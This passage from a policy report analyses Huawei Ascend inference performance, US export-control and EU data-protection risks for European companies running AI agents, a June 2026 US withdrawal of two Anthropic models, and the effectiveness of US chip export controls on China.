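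Huawei's own figures are consistent with this. Huawei Cloud (2026) advertises a speed of at least 100 tokens per second (one every 10 milliseconds or less) and a throughput of 5 million tokens per second across 1,000 cards. If the throughput counts only output tokens, each card produces 5,000 per second, which is between the results for M4 and V4.1 Flash on the 950DT at this speed. The figure is therefore plausible for a medium-sized model, but Huawei did not name the model it used.

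Huawei Cloud also promises 99.95% availability, which allows 4.4 hours of downtime a year. According to TechNode, it promises to restore operations within ten minutes of a failure. A buyer should find out whether the contract includes these figures and what Huawei pays if it misses them.

A company could also use Ascend indirectly, by buying tokens from DeepSeek. At DeepSeek's off-peak prices, the input for the forty-turn task would cost about 2 cents, compared with $1.60 at Claude Opus prices. The company wouldn't know which chips served each request, and its prompts would leave Europe.

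### The legal risk of using Ascend

The US guidance of May 2025 lists the Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D as examples but does not mention the 950. However, BIS applies the guidance to any Chinese-designed chip that exceeds the limits in US export rules. The main limit for data-centre chips is a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800. TPP is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operand. The 950DT is rated at 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 8,000.

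Bloomberg Law's *US Warns That Using Huawei AI Chip ‘Anywhere’ Breaks Its Rules* (2025) reported BIS's initial statement that using Ascend chips "anywhere in the world" violates US controls. BIS later withdrew that phrase, according to Timewell, a Japanese vendor of export-compliance software. The published version still covers companies outside the United States, so the change makes little practical difference to European users.

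The law firm Crowell & Moring concludes in *U.S. Department of Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration’s AI Diffusion Export Control Rule* that the guidance amounts to a ban on use by both US and non-US persons, and that none of the usual licence exceptions apply. Timewell points out that the guidance is BIS's interpretation of an older rule, not a new law, and that a company could dispute that interpretation.

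The outcome of such a dispute would probably depend on what the company knew. The rule applies only to someone who knows of a violation, but under US export law, being aware that a violation is highly probable counts as knowing, and BIS declared a violation highly probable. Freshfields, another law firm, compares the guidance to a letter that puts the whole industry on notice. A company that has read the guidance can hardly claim ignorance, but it could still argue that its supplier had the necessary licences or that US law does not apply to a Chinese chip.

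The penalties for losing that argument include fines, imprisonment and the loss of export privileges, which could cut a company off from US goods and software, including Nvidia's chips. A manufacturer with US factories and customers has far more to lose than a small local firm.

The type of purchase matters too. Running agents on Ascend cards in the company's own server room clearly counts as using them. Renting whole cards in China probably does too. Buying tokens from a service that may run on Ascend is less direct, but BIS does not exempt it.

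BIS makes an exception for companies that obtain a chip solely to analyse its technical capabilities. A trial with real customers' files would be hard to fit into that exception. Before any other use, BIS expects a buyer to confirm with the supplier that the US authorised both the transfer of the production technology from the chip's designer to the factory and the delivery of the finished chip from the factory. A supplier of Ascend chips is unlikely to be able to show either authorisation.

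The guidance's legal basis is a provision that extends US control to foreign chips made with US technology. BIS kept that provision when it revised its chip rules in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The revision formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that the previous US administration had drawn up.

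Obeying the US guidance can also create legal problems. China's commerce ministry responded in May 2025 that anyone who helps carry it out may violate China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law. A European company with business in both countries should therefore be careful how it explains a decision to reject Ascend.

### European rules on suppliers and data

EU law does not ban companies from renting Huawei's AI chips. The restrictions on Huawei mainly concern mobile networks, where the European Commission considers it a much riskier supplier than its competitors. German operators, for example, agreed in 2024 to remove Huawei components from the core of their 5G networks by the end of 2026. But in January 2026, the Commission proposed letting the EU restrict high-risk suppliers in other critical sectors too. A hospital or energy company that builds its agents around Huawei's Ascend chips could later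 have to remove them.

Data protection is the more immediate obstacle if the cards are in China. A company may send personal data there only with safeguards, usually standard contractual clauses, and must check whether Chinese law would undermine them. China's National Intelligence Law requires organisations to support state intelligence work. Ireland's regulator fined TikTok €530 million in 2025, mostly because staff in China could access European users' data.

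Huawei Cloud lets customers hold their own encryption keys and offers confidential inference, which is meant to protect data while the chip processes it. These features could make a data transfer easier to defend. However, the protection depends on Huawei's hardware and software, so a customer who distrusts Huawei would need an independent audit.

The European Commission has approved a framework that lets certified US companies receive European personal data, and the EU's General Court upheld it in September 2025. US authorities can still use the CLOUD Act to order an American provider to hand over data it controls, even if the servers are in Frankfurt, though the provider can contest the order.

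US law also applies to American chips in data centres owned by Europeans. Since November 19, 2026, a data centre anywhere in the world may need a US licence if it uses advanced US chips to supply a lot of computing power to companies with a Chinese parent. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires data centres to check who owns their customers, directly or indirectly. The threshold for computing power is a total TPP of 12 million, and Morrison Foerster explains that sites networked to work as one count together. A B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so about 333 of them would reach the threshold.

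Most European companies will notice only an extra question on a form, but a company with a Chinese parent could lose its service if its provider has many such customers and no licence. Providers that already exceeded the threshold have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence.

The table shows who can interfere with each option, assuming the European provider has no US parent and does no business in the United States.

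| Option | Who could stop the service | What else could be cut off | Foreign state with the most direct route to the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| US model through its API | The provider or the US government | The model itself | United States |
| Open-weight model at a US cloud | The provider or the US government | New chips and updates | United States |
| Open-weight model on Nvidia chips at a European provider | The provider | New chips and updates | None |
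| Open-weight model on the company's own Nvidia chips | No outside company | New chips and updates | None |
| Huawei's chips in China | The operator or the Chinese government | New chips and updates | China |
| European chips on the company's own premises | No outside company | New chips from Asian foundries | None |

### The June 2026 withdrawal

A government order can quickly make a model unavailable, as Anthropic's customers learned in June 2026. On June 12, the US government barred all foreign nationals, including those in the United States and on Anthropic's staff, from using Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. To comply, Anthropic had to disable both models for every customer, according to Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026). The Commerce Department lifted the order on June 30 after reviewing national security concerns, as Miller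 reports in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026). Anthropic planned to start restoring access the next day.

The order applied to the models, not to chips. A German company that used Fable 5 lost access for 19 days, and would have lost it even if the model had run on European hardware. Another German company that ran DeepSeek's open-weight model on Nvidia GPUs could keep using it. But if the United States had stopped GPU sales to Germany, the first company could have kept using Fable 5 on servers outside Germany, while the second would have been limited to the GPUs it already owned.

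A company depends separately on its model and its chips, and replacing one does not protect it from losing the other. A provider can switch off a model within hours, but an installed GPU keeps working without its manufacturer, even though its owner gradually runs out of spare parts and security updates. If hardware lasts five years, a ban on new chips would leave most owners years to find a replacement.

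The November revision also deleted the general export category for model weights that the AI Diffusion Rule had created, as Morrison Foerster notes. The government could still act as it did against Anthropic in June, because that order covered two named models rather than a general category.

### How to stay able to move

An open-weight model gives a company the most freedom, because the company can keep a copy and run it at any provider with suitable hardware. DeepSeek engineers its models to work on both Nvidia and Huawei chips, according to Bruegel's *Stack battles*. A company that uses one of these models can start on Nvidia and could later move to Huawei's Ascend chips.

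Serving software such as vLLM and SGLang hides most differences between chips, but not those between models. Prompts that work well with Claude may work badly with DeepSeek, and models vary in how reliably they call tools. Developers should keep model-specific code separate and store session records in a format that other models can read.

The company can check whether a move would work by replaying its own agent traces. It might record 200 representative tasks, including the longest ones, and run them on each candidate system with realistic pauses between turns. For each system it should record:

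- the share of tasks completed correctly
- the 90th percentile of the wait for the first token, and the output speed
- the cache hit rate
- the total cost per completed task

M4's heavy token use shows why cost per token is not enough. The company should repeat the test whenever the provider changes the model, engine or chips. It should also occasionally send some live work to the backup, because an unused backup may fail when needed.

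Contracts can make switching providers faster. A customer can ask the provider to state where it processes data, which chips it uses, and how much notice it gives before withdrawing a model. The provider should also promise to report government demands when the law allows it. Under the EU's Data Act, a cloud provider may require no more than two months' notice from a departing customer and must normally complete the move within 30 days. No contract clause can override an order like the one in June, so a company that needs uninterrupted service should have a second contract with a provider not affected by such an order.

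### An example: an insurer with health records

Suppose a German health insurer has 400 claims handlers who use AI agents to read medical files, with up to 200 agents working at once. The insurer wants nine out of ten requests to receive a first token within one second, and output of at least 50 tokens per second. The files must stay in the EU, and the work must not stop for more than a day because of a foreign government's order.

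Huawei's Shantou cluster would probably meet the speed requirement but fail the data requirement. A US API could use servers in Europe, but the insurer would probably have to test its speed first because the estimated wait for Codex is 3.1 seconds. The API would also fail the last requirement unless the insurer had a backup. Four of Axelera's Europa chips would be too slow for a large model.

DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on B200s at a European provider could meet all four requirements. In doubleAI's test, 1,024 agents received about 40 tokens per second each, and each GPU produced nearly 5,000 tokens per second, so the test probably needed eight GPUs or fewer. The standard vLLM engine had a third of that peak throughput, which would still support about 340 agents on one eight-GPU server. The insurer could rent two servers at different sites, so either could take over all the work.

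Renting the 16 GPUs at Spheron's price would cost about $730,000 a year around the clock, or $209,000 for 2,500 office hours. The same money would buy about 1,390 or 400 API tasks per working day at $2.10 each. Renting is therefore cheaper than the API if each handler starts more than about 3.5 tasks a day, or more than one if the servers run only in office hours. Two engineers at an assumed $200,000 a year each would raise both thresholds by almost two tasks.

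The quality of the model could outweigh all of this. If each failed task takes a claims handler half an hour at $50 an hour, ten more failures per hundred tasks add $2.50 to the cost of each task, which is more than the whole price of the API. The insurer should therefore compare the models on its own claims before choosing a provider.

Other facts could change the choice. If the files contained no personal data and the work could run overnight, the insurer could accept much slower hardware and choose by price. If the insurer had a Chinese parent, its 16 GPUs would use less than 5% of the US threshold, but it would still need to know how much of the threshold the provider's other customers had already used. Huawei would become a serious candidate if a European company operated its cards inside the EU, BIS authorised their use, and a 950DT rented for less than about $1.94 an hour, 37% of Spheron's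 price for a B200.

### Is independence worth the price?

A company can treat the extra cost of independence like an insurance premium. The June withdrawal covered 12 full working days. If the insurer had relied on the API and each handler had lost an hour a day, the withdrawal would have cost it $240,000. Reserving one eight-GPU server all year as a backup costs about $366,000, so it would pay off only if such an interruption happened more than once every eight months.

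Preparing to move is much cheaper. Renting both servers for 19 days would cost about $38,000, plus the cost of testing an open-weight model in advance. The insurer might not have needed the servers, because the order covered only two models and the company could have tried an older Claude model first. For many companies, buying the best US model and keeping a tested backup is therefore better than paying for permanent independence. A small European provider may also be less reliable or less secure than a large US cloud, so the more independent service could be interrupted more often.

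The case for paying more is strongest for companies that could not arrange a replacement at short notice. After a large withdrawal, thousands of customers would look for GPUs on the same day, and the price that Spheron listed in a quiet week might no longer be available. The next order could also last longer than 19 days. Hospitals, banks and public authorities may have to keep working whatever the cost, and some hold data that they do not want any foreign state to obtain. For them, the permanent system has value beyond the lost hours it would prevent.

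European enterprises can recover part of the cost of an independent system by using it every day. An insurer could run routine claims on its reserved server, process archives there overnight, and send only the hardest cases to a US model after removing personal details. If the US model became unavailable, claims handlers would have to do more of those cases themselves, but most of the work would continue.

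Paying extra for independence from US chips is harder to justify at present. Non-US chips do not protect a company against losing access to a US model, and a company with working Nvidia GPUs has time to react if supplies stop. Switching to Ascend chips would expose a company to Chinese decisions instead of US ones, and the risk of US penalties would remain. A company that wants to support European chips can start with small models and low-priority work, and design its software so that it can move larger agents to those chips later.

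## What the evidence implies for US export controls

US export controls have not prevented Chinese companies from running capable AI agents on Chinese chips. The controls have helped keep those chips scarce, and Chinese developers still prefer US hardware for training. US officials have more than one aim for the controls, and whether the controls have succeeded depends on which aim they are judged against.

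### What the controls cover

As of December 2026, the controls apply to finished chips, chipmaking equipment, high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and some rented computing. Exporters need a licence to send data-centre chips to China if their total processing performance (TPP) exceeds 4,800, and the US government refuses licences for the fastest chips by default. The equipment controls keep Chinese foundries from buying the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits on silicon and come almost exclusively from the Dutch company ASML.

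In guidance of May 31, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) confirmed that chip exporters also need a licence to supply companies outside China whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China. These companies could still rent US chips in someone else's data centre. The November 2026 rule limits this by requiring a licence once a data centre supplies Chinese-owned companies with the computing power of a few hundred B200s. BIS exempted recommender systems, which choose products or posts for online shops and social networks.

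The same rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. Shipments to US-owned companies there are exempt if the exporter reports them.

### From the first rules to the H200

BIS introduced the first broad controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment on October 7, 2022, and revised them a year later in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). Nvidia responded to each round with a slower chip for China, first the H800 and then the H20.

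A weakness of limits based on computing speed is that Nvidia could legally sell China the H20, a chip that was poor at training but good at decode. Nvidia rates the H20 at about 0.3 PFLOPS in FP8, less than a third of the Ascend 950DT's speed, but its memory bandwidth is 4 TB/s, the same as the 950DT's.

In December 2024, BIS restricted HBM and more equipment through *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). A month later, *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) required foundries to check more carefully whom they were making advanced chips for. By then, TSMC had made large numbers of dies that ended up in Huawei's chips. BIS also issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), a worldwide licensing system that it never enforced.

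Policy on sales to China then changed direction. In April 2025 the Commerce Department required a licence for the H20, which froze Chinese orders. In July Nvidia announced that it would get the licences. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had personally lobbied President Trump, according to Blablová and Rahman.

In January 2026 BIS went further and agreed to consider sales of the much faster H200 case by case, in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). A chip qualifies if its TPP is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6.5 TB/s. The H200 has a TPP of about 15,800, twice the 950DT's, and a bandwidth of 4.8 TB/s. The B200 exceeds both limits. The exporter must show that the sale will not delay US orders, and China may receive at most half as many units of a product as US customers have. An independent US laboratory must test each shipment,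 and the buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely.

China has limited purchases too. Its internet regulator summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over alleged security risks in the H20. In January 2026, Reuters reported that Chinese customs had told agents not to admit the H200, and later that Beijing had approved a first batch. Bruegel says the Chinese government favours domestic chips in procurement and supports their makers with subsidies and cheap energy. By May 2026, Nvidia said it had "largely conceded" the Chinese market to Huawei. Even when the US permits the sale of a chip, therefore, Chinese companies may not be able to buy it.

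### Four aims and how to judge them

BIS justifies the November rule on the grounds that advanced models could help with weapons development, cyber-espionage and disinformation, and it refers to both training and running such models. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) also commits the agency to promoting the use of US technology worldwide. The same evidence can count for one of these aims and against another.

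| Aim | Evidence of success | Evidence of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Deny China capable AI | Chinese models cannot do the work of recent US agents | Chinese models do such work, even if they arrive later |
| Slow China's frontier training | The lag behind US models grows, and Chinese companies delay or shrink training runs | The lag shrinks, or Chinese companies train leading models on Chinese chips |
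| Limit how many agents China can run | High prices, rationing, and far less computing power than in the US | Plentiful service at low prices, with Chinese capacity catching up |
| Keep other countries on US technology | New data centres abroad keep choosing US chips | Foreign customers sign and renew large Ascend contracts |

On the evidence so far, the controls have failed at the first aim. Chinese companies have several models that can work as coding agents, and DeepSeek serves one of them on Ascend fast enough for a developer to wait for the result. China is still behind the best US models, as M4's results on long software tasks show. A US official could count that as success by defining "capable" as equal to those models, but the lag is evidence for the second aim, since it does not stop anyone from misusing a model that is already good enough.

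The evidence best supports the third aim, limiting the number of agents, though only in relative terms. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 950DTs. If 60,000 of them handled decode at about 60 users per card and the rest handled prefill, they could serve roughly 3.6 million V4.1 Flash agents at once, assuming 500 output tokens per request. That is far fewer agents than Nvidia's output could support, but far more than a hacking campaign would need. Limiting the number of agents could therefore reduce China's economic and scientific gains from AI without offering much protection against a single dangerous operation.

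### The case that the controls have backfired

Huang is the best-known critic of the controls. In 2025 he said that China was "right behind us" and argued that the United States needs to keep exporting chips to keep its lead in AI. He had also warned that the H20 restrictions would cost Nvidia $5.5 billion, so he has a clear financial interest in the argument.

But the argument does not depend on him. Before the controls, Nvidia had about 90% of China's AI chip market. Huang put its share at 50% in May 2025, and a year later Nvidia said it had largely conceded the market. Bruegel describes the result as a captive market created by both US restrictions and Chinese incentives. *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, cites Chinese analysts who expect that tighter controls and demand for affordable AI could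 speed up the move to domestic chips.

A captive market can help Huawei improve its chips as well as sell them. Epoch AI, which otherwise stresses Huawei's weaknesses, explains that Chinese laboratories short of computing power have a strong reason to write efficient low-level code for Ascend. As they write it, they find faults in Huawei's software, and they can tell Huawei early what their next models will need. Better software and chips then attract more developers, as they did for Nvidia. DeepSeek's production code for the 950DT suggests that this process has begun, since other companies can now use code that Huawei did not have to write alone.

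Scarcity has also affected model design. MiniMax gave limited HBM as a main reason for M4's architecture, which keeps most of its cache on SSDs. But Chinese developers would have had a reason to build efficient models anyway, since such models save money on any hardware, and US companies can study the published designs and run them on faster chips. Both points weaken the evidence that export controls have backfired.

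Exports of Huawei's cloud service matter for the fourth aim. Since November 30, foreign customers have been able to rent Ascend 950 computing power, and demand is reportedly strong in Southeast Asia. Four of the five countries in the November rule are in that region. A Malaysian company that must now wait for a US licence has a new reason to consider Huawei, so the rule may help with the third aim while undermining the fourth. Huawei's main obstacle abroad is supply, because every card it uses for foreign customers is unavailable to Chinese companies.

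### The case that they work

Epoch AI argues that the controls limit how many chips Huawei can make, by restricting HBM and lithography, and how fast each chip is, by keeping Huawei on an older manufacturing process. The results in earlier sections fit this account. An Ascend card does about a third of a competitor card's work, and Huawei will make less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Blablová and Rahman similarly judged in 2025 that the costs would put China at a substantial disadvantage for the rest of the decade.

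Huawei's output would be smaller still without foreign parts. Epoch AI estimates that 430,000 of the 1.5 million Ascends made in 2026 are older 910Cs with stockpiled or smuggled HBM, and another 80,000 are 950DTs with smuggled HBM. By that estimate, about a third of the chips depend on foreign memory. TSMC also made more than 2 million Ascend 910B dies that reached Huawei through shell companies. Some of Huawei's success therefore reflects gaps in enforcement rather than controls that fail even when companies obey them.

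Chinese developers say they are short of chips. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in a 2024 interview that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money. According to the leaked transcript from July 2026, the company had only about 16,000 Huawei accelerators. But developers have an interest in saying they are short, since they may want more chips from Huawei or looser rules from Washington. The prices companies pay are stronger evidence of a shortage. Nvidia servers cost about three times as much in China as in the United States, and Chinese companies still buy them.

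Trade statistics show part of this demand. Nanos and colleagues point out that China reports importing 75 times as much server value from Taiwan as Taiwan reports exporting to China, mainly because China counts goods by where they were made and Taiwan counts them by where it ships them. A Taiwanese server that passes through Malaysia therefore appears only in China's figure. The category includes ordinary servers, which are legal to sell, but machines arriving from Malaysia and Indonesia are worth $350,000 to $450,000 on average, close to the US price of an eight-GPU Nvidia server.

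Nanos and colleagues estimate that this trade is worth at least $11 billion in 2026. If all of that money bought such servers at $400,000 each, China received 27,500 servers containing 220,000 GPUs. That is about a third of the 690,000 B200s equivalent to their 1.5-gigawatt total. They believe the largest source is chips re-exported from the United States, but their evidence for the rest comes mostly from private data.

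Both sides of the debate over export controls can cite the smuggling, since it shows that the controls leak and that Chinese buyers do not yet regard Ascend as an equal substitute. The November rule seems to have reduced the leak quickly. According to press reports cited by Nanos and colleagues, Nvidia has told the companies that build its AI servers to stop supplying Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, and data-centre operators with Chinese tenants are looking for buyers for their Nvidia chips. Nanos and colleagues also mention a legal route that remains open, which is for Chinese companies to build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad.

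### What would have happened otherwise

If the United States had never restricted AI chip exports, Nvidia could match all the computing power Huawei will make by sending China only 4% of its 2026 output. Sending 10% would give China 2.6 times Huawei's output. Some of those chips would otherwise have gone to other customers, because the world's supply of HBM is limited. China would still almost certainly have more computing power than it has now, and far more of the kind that suits training.

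Without controls on chip sales, Huawei would probably have fewer customers and worse software. DeepSeek would have had little reason to spend months on Ascend code if it could have bought all the B200s it wanted. So the critics are right that chip controls help Huawei in this respect. But controls on equipment and HBM limit what Huawei can sell. Without them, it could get better dies and more memory. TSMC's reported yield is 90%, SMIC's is under 50%, and TSMC's best process fits twice as many transistors in the same area, so a wafer from that process could provide at least 3.6 times as many working transistors as one from SMIC.

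If the controls had had no gaps, Huawei could not have made the chips that use foreign memory. Removing them from Epoch AI's estimate would cut its 2026 output from 880,000 H100-equivalents to about 500,000. Three quarters of the remaining output would come from the 950PR, whose slow memory suits prefill better than decode. China would also lack the smuggled Nvidia chips, which have nearly twice the computing power of all the Ascends made in 2026. DeepSeek could still run a fast service on a few thousand cards, but everyone else would have much less capacity.

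Neither case supports crediting or blaming the controls alone for Huawei's progress. China named AI hardware as a weak point in a national plan in 2017 and has put large sums into its chip industry since then. Huawei released its first Ascend 910 in 2019, three years before the broad chip controls. The US government had already put Huawei on its trade blacklist that year, but the Chinese effort was also under way. Even with free access to Nvidia's chips, China would probably still have subsidised a domestic rival, because it could not be sure that the access would last.

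### Why a good inference chip may be a poor training chip

DeepSeek's results show that Ascend can run a finished model, but training demands more of the hardware. To train on one token, the system calculates the model's prediction, works out how each parameter contributed to the error, and adjusts the parameters. This takes about three times as much arithmetic as running the model:

training operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

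Training a model means processing huge numbers of tokens at once, so the usual limit is computing speed, where Ascend is furthest behind. Training also needs several times as much memory per parameter as running the model, because the system stores intermediate results and a record of past adjustments to the parameters.

In raw computing power alone, 950DTs could handle a large training run. Training a model that uses 66 billion parameters per token, as M4 does, on an assumed 30 trillion tokens would take about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations. 10,000 950DTs would need 46 days to do this if they reached 30% of their FP8 rating.

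Keeping the training run going is harder, because all the cards normally have to exchange results before the next step, so one fault can stop all of them. At the failure rate of Meta's Llama 3.1 run, 10,000 cards would have almost five interruptions a day, or more than 200 in 46 days. The software must also correctly calculate the model's errors and the adjustments to its weights, which inference code such as DeepInfer does not do. Small numerical faults that would barely change one answer can build up over weeks of training and ruin the model.

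The record of training models on Huawei's Ascend chips is mixed. iFLYTEK, a Chinese AI company, reportedly trained a language model entirely on domestic hardware as early as January 2024. But according to Epoch AI, DeepSeek could not complete a training run for its R2 model on Ascend, even with Huawei's engineers on site, and returned to Nvidia. Blablová and Rahman note that Huawei's own published runs had used only several thousand chips, and that ByteDance and Tencent planned to use Huawei's chips for inference and keep their Nvidia chips for training.

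DeepSeek's failed attempt came before the Ascend 950, which supports CUDA's programming style and should be easier to write code for. The failure therefore does not prove that the new chip cannot train a frontier model. To show that it can, a company would have to train one from start to finish on the 950DT and publish the number of cards used, the share of their rated speed they reached, and the time lost to faults.

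### How inference feeds training and research

Good inference can nevertheless help a company train better models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the successful behaviour more likely. Generating the attempts is inference, so a company can do it on Ascend and use its scarce Nvidia chips to update the model.

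Based on DeepSeek's figures, 1,000 decode cards producing about 8,300 output tokens per second each could generate the output for 36 million forty-turn attempts a day with V4.1 Flash. Prefill would need about 1,600 more cards. The company would also need about 60,000 sandboxes running at once, so CPUs and the supply of useful tasks could become bottlenecks before the accelerators did. With a model like M4, the same decode cards would generate about a fifth as many attempts.

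Splitting the work between two kinds of chip has drawbacks. After each update, the company must send the new weights to every machine that generates attempts. The two kinds of chip also round numbers differently, so the model that generates the attempts behaves slightly differently from the one that learns from them, which can make training unstable. Engineers can correct for part of this difference. DeepSeek's published results do not cover splitting the work this way.

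Inference also supports AI research directly. Agents can write code, plan experiments and analyse results, and a laboratory with more inference capacity can run more of them, although a shortage of training chips would still slow it down because many experiments involve training a model. The distinction between inference chips and training chips is therefore less useful for policy than it was when models learned almost entirely from existing text. A rule that let China buy fast decode chips because they are poorly suited to training, as the early rules did with the H20, would now help China train models more than it did then.

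### Selling more chips or tightening the other controls

Selling China more Nvidia chips would be the fastest way to increase its computing power. An H200 has the same computing speed as an H100, so 880,000 H200s would match the computing speed of Huawei's entire 2026 output. H200s would be especially valuable for training because they run mature software and are about twice as fast as Huawei's 950DT at FP8 calculations.

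Supporters of chip sales to China hope the sales would keep Chinese developers on Nvidia's platform and weaken Huawei. In the short term, sales would probably not reduce the number of Ascends in use. The Ascend 950DT is already in short supply, so Huawei could sell nearly every chip it made even if China also imported H200s. Sales might slow improvements to Huawei's software because laboratories would have less reason to work on it. But Beijing can limit that effect by restricting imports again, and companies that remember the H20 freeze have reason to keep a domestic alternative. The cap on H200 sales would also rise only as US customers bought more H200s, and those customers are moving to newer chips.

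Tighter controls on equipment and HBM would take longer to have an effect. Epoch AI projects that with Chinese memory alone, Huawei would produce just under a million H100-equivalents in 2028. If new controls halved that supply, a sale of 500,000 H200s would more than replace the loss. The controls could have a much larger effect by 2030. In Epoch AI's scenario of very rapid growth in Chinese HBM, Huawei makes 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents that year, so halving the supply would remove 6 to 9 million.

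Existing equipment controls have gaps. Stacking chips requires tools to thin wafers, cut them, and bond the layers, and Epoch AI finds that the controls don't cover most of these tools. For one etching step, the rules restrict Lam Research, a US company, but not its Japanese competitor Tokyo Electron. Besi, a Dutch company that leads the market for one type of bonding machine, made 45% of its sales in China in the last quarter of 2025, up from about 27% in the first half of the year. Huawei plans to use this type of bonding to stack computing layers in its Ascend chips from 2030.

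Closing these gaps would require cooperation from Japan and the Netherlands. It would also bring Chinese toolmakers more customers, as the chip controls did for Huawei. One of these toolmakers, Naura, introduced its own bonding machine in March 2026. Advance warning would reduce the effect of new controls by giving Chinese companies time to stockpile. They bought most of their 13 million foreign HBM stacks in the last months before the 2024 restrictions began.

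If the main aim is to limit how much AI China can train and run, the evidence favours tightening the HBM and equipment controls over selling more chips. Equipment sales are also harder to reverse than chip sales. The United States can stop selling H200s at any time, although the ones already in China would keep working for years. A chipmaking machine sold today will keep producing new chips, which the United States cannot take back.
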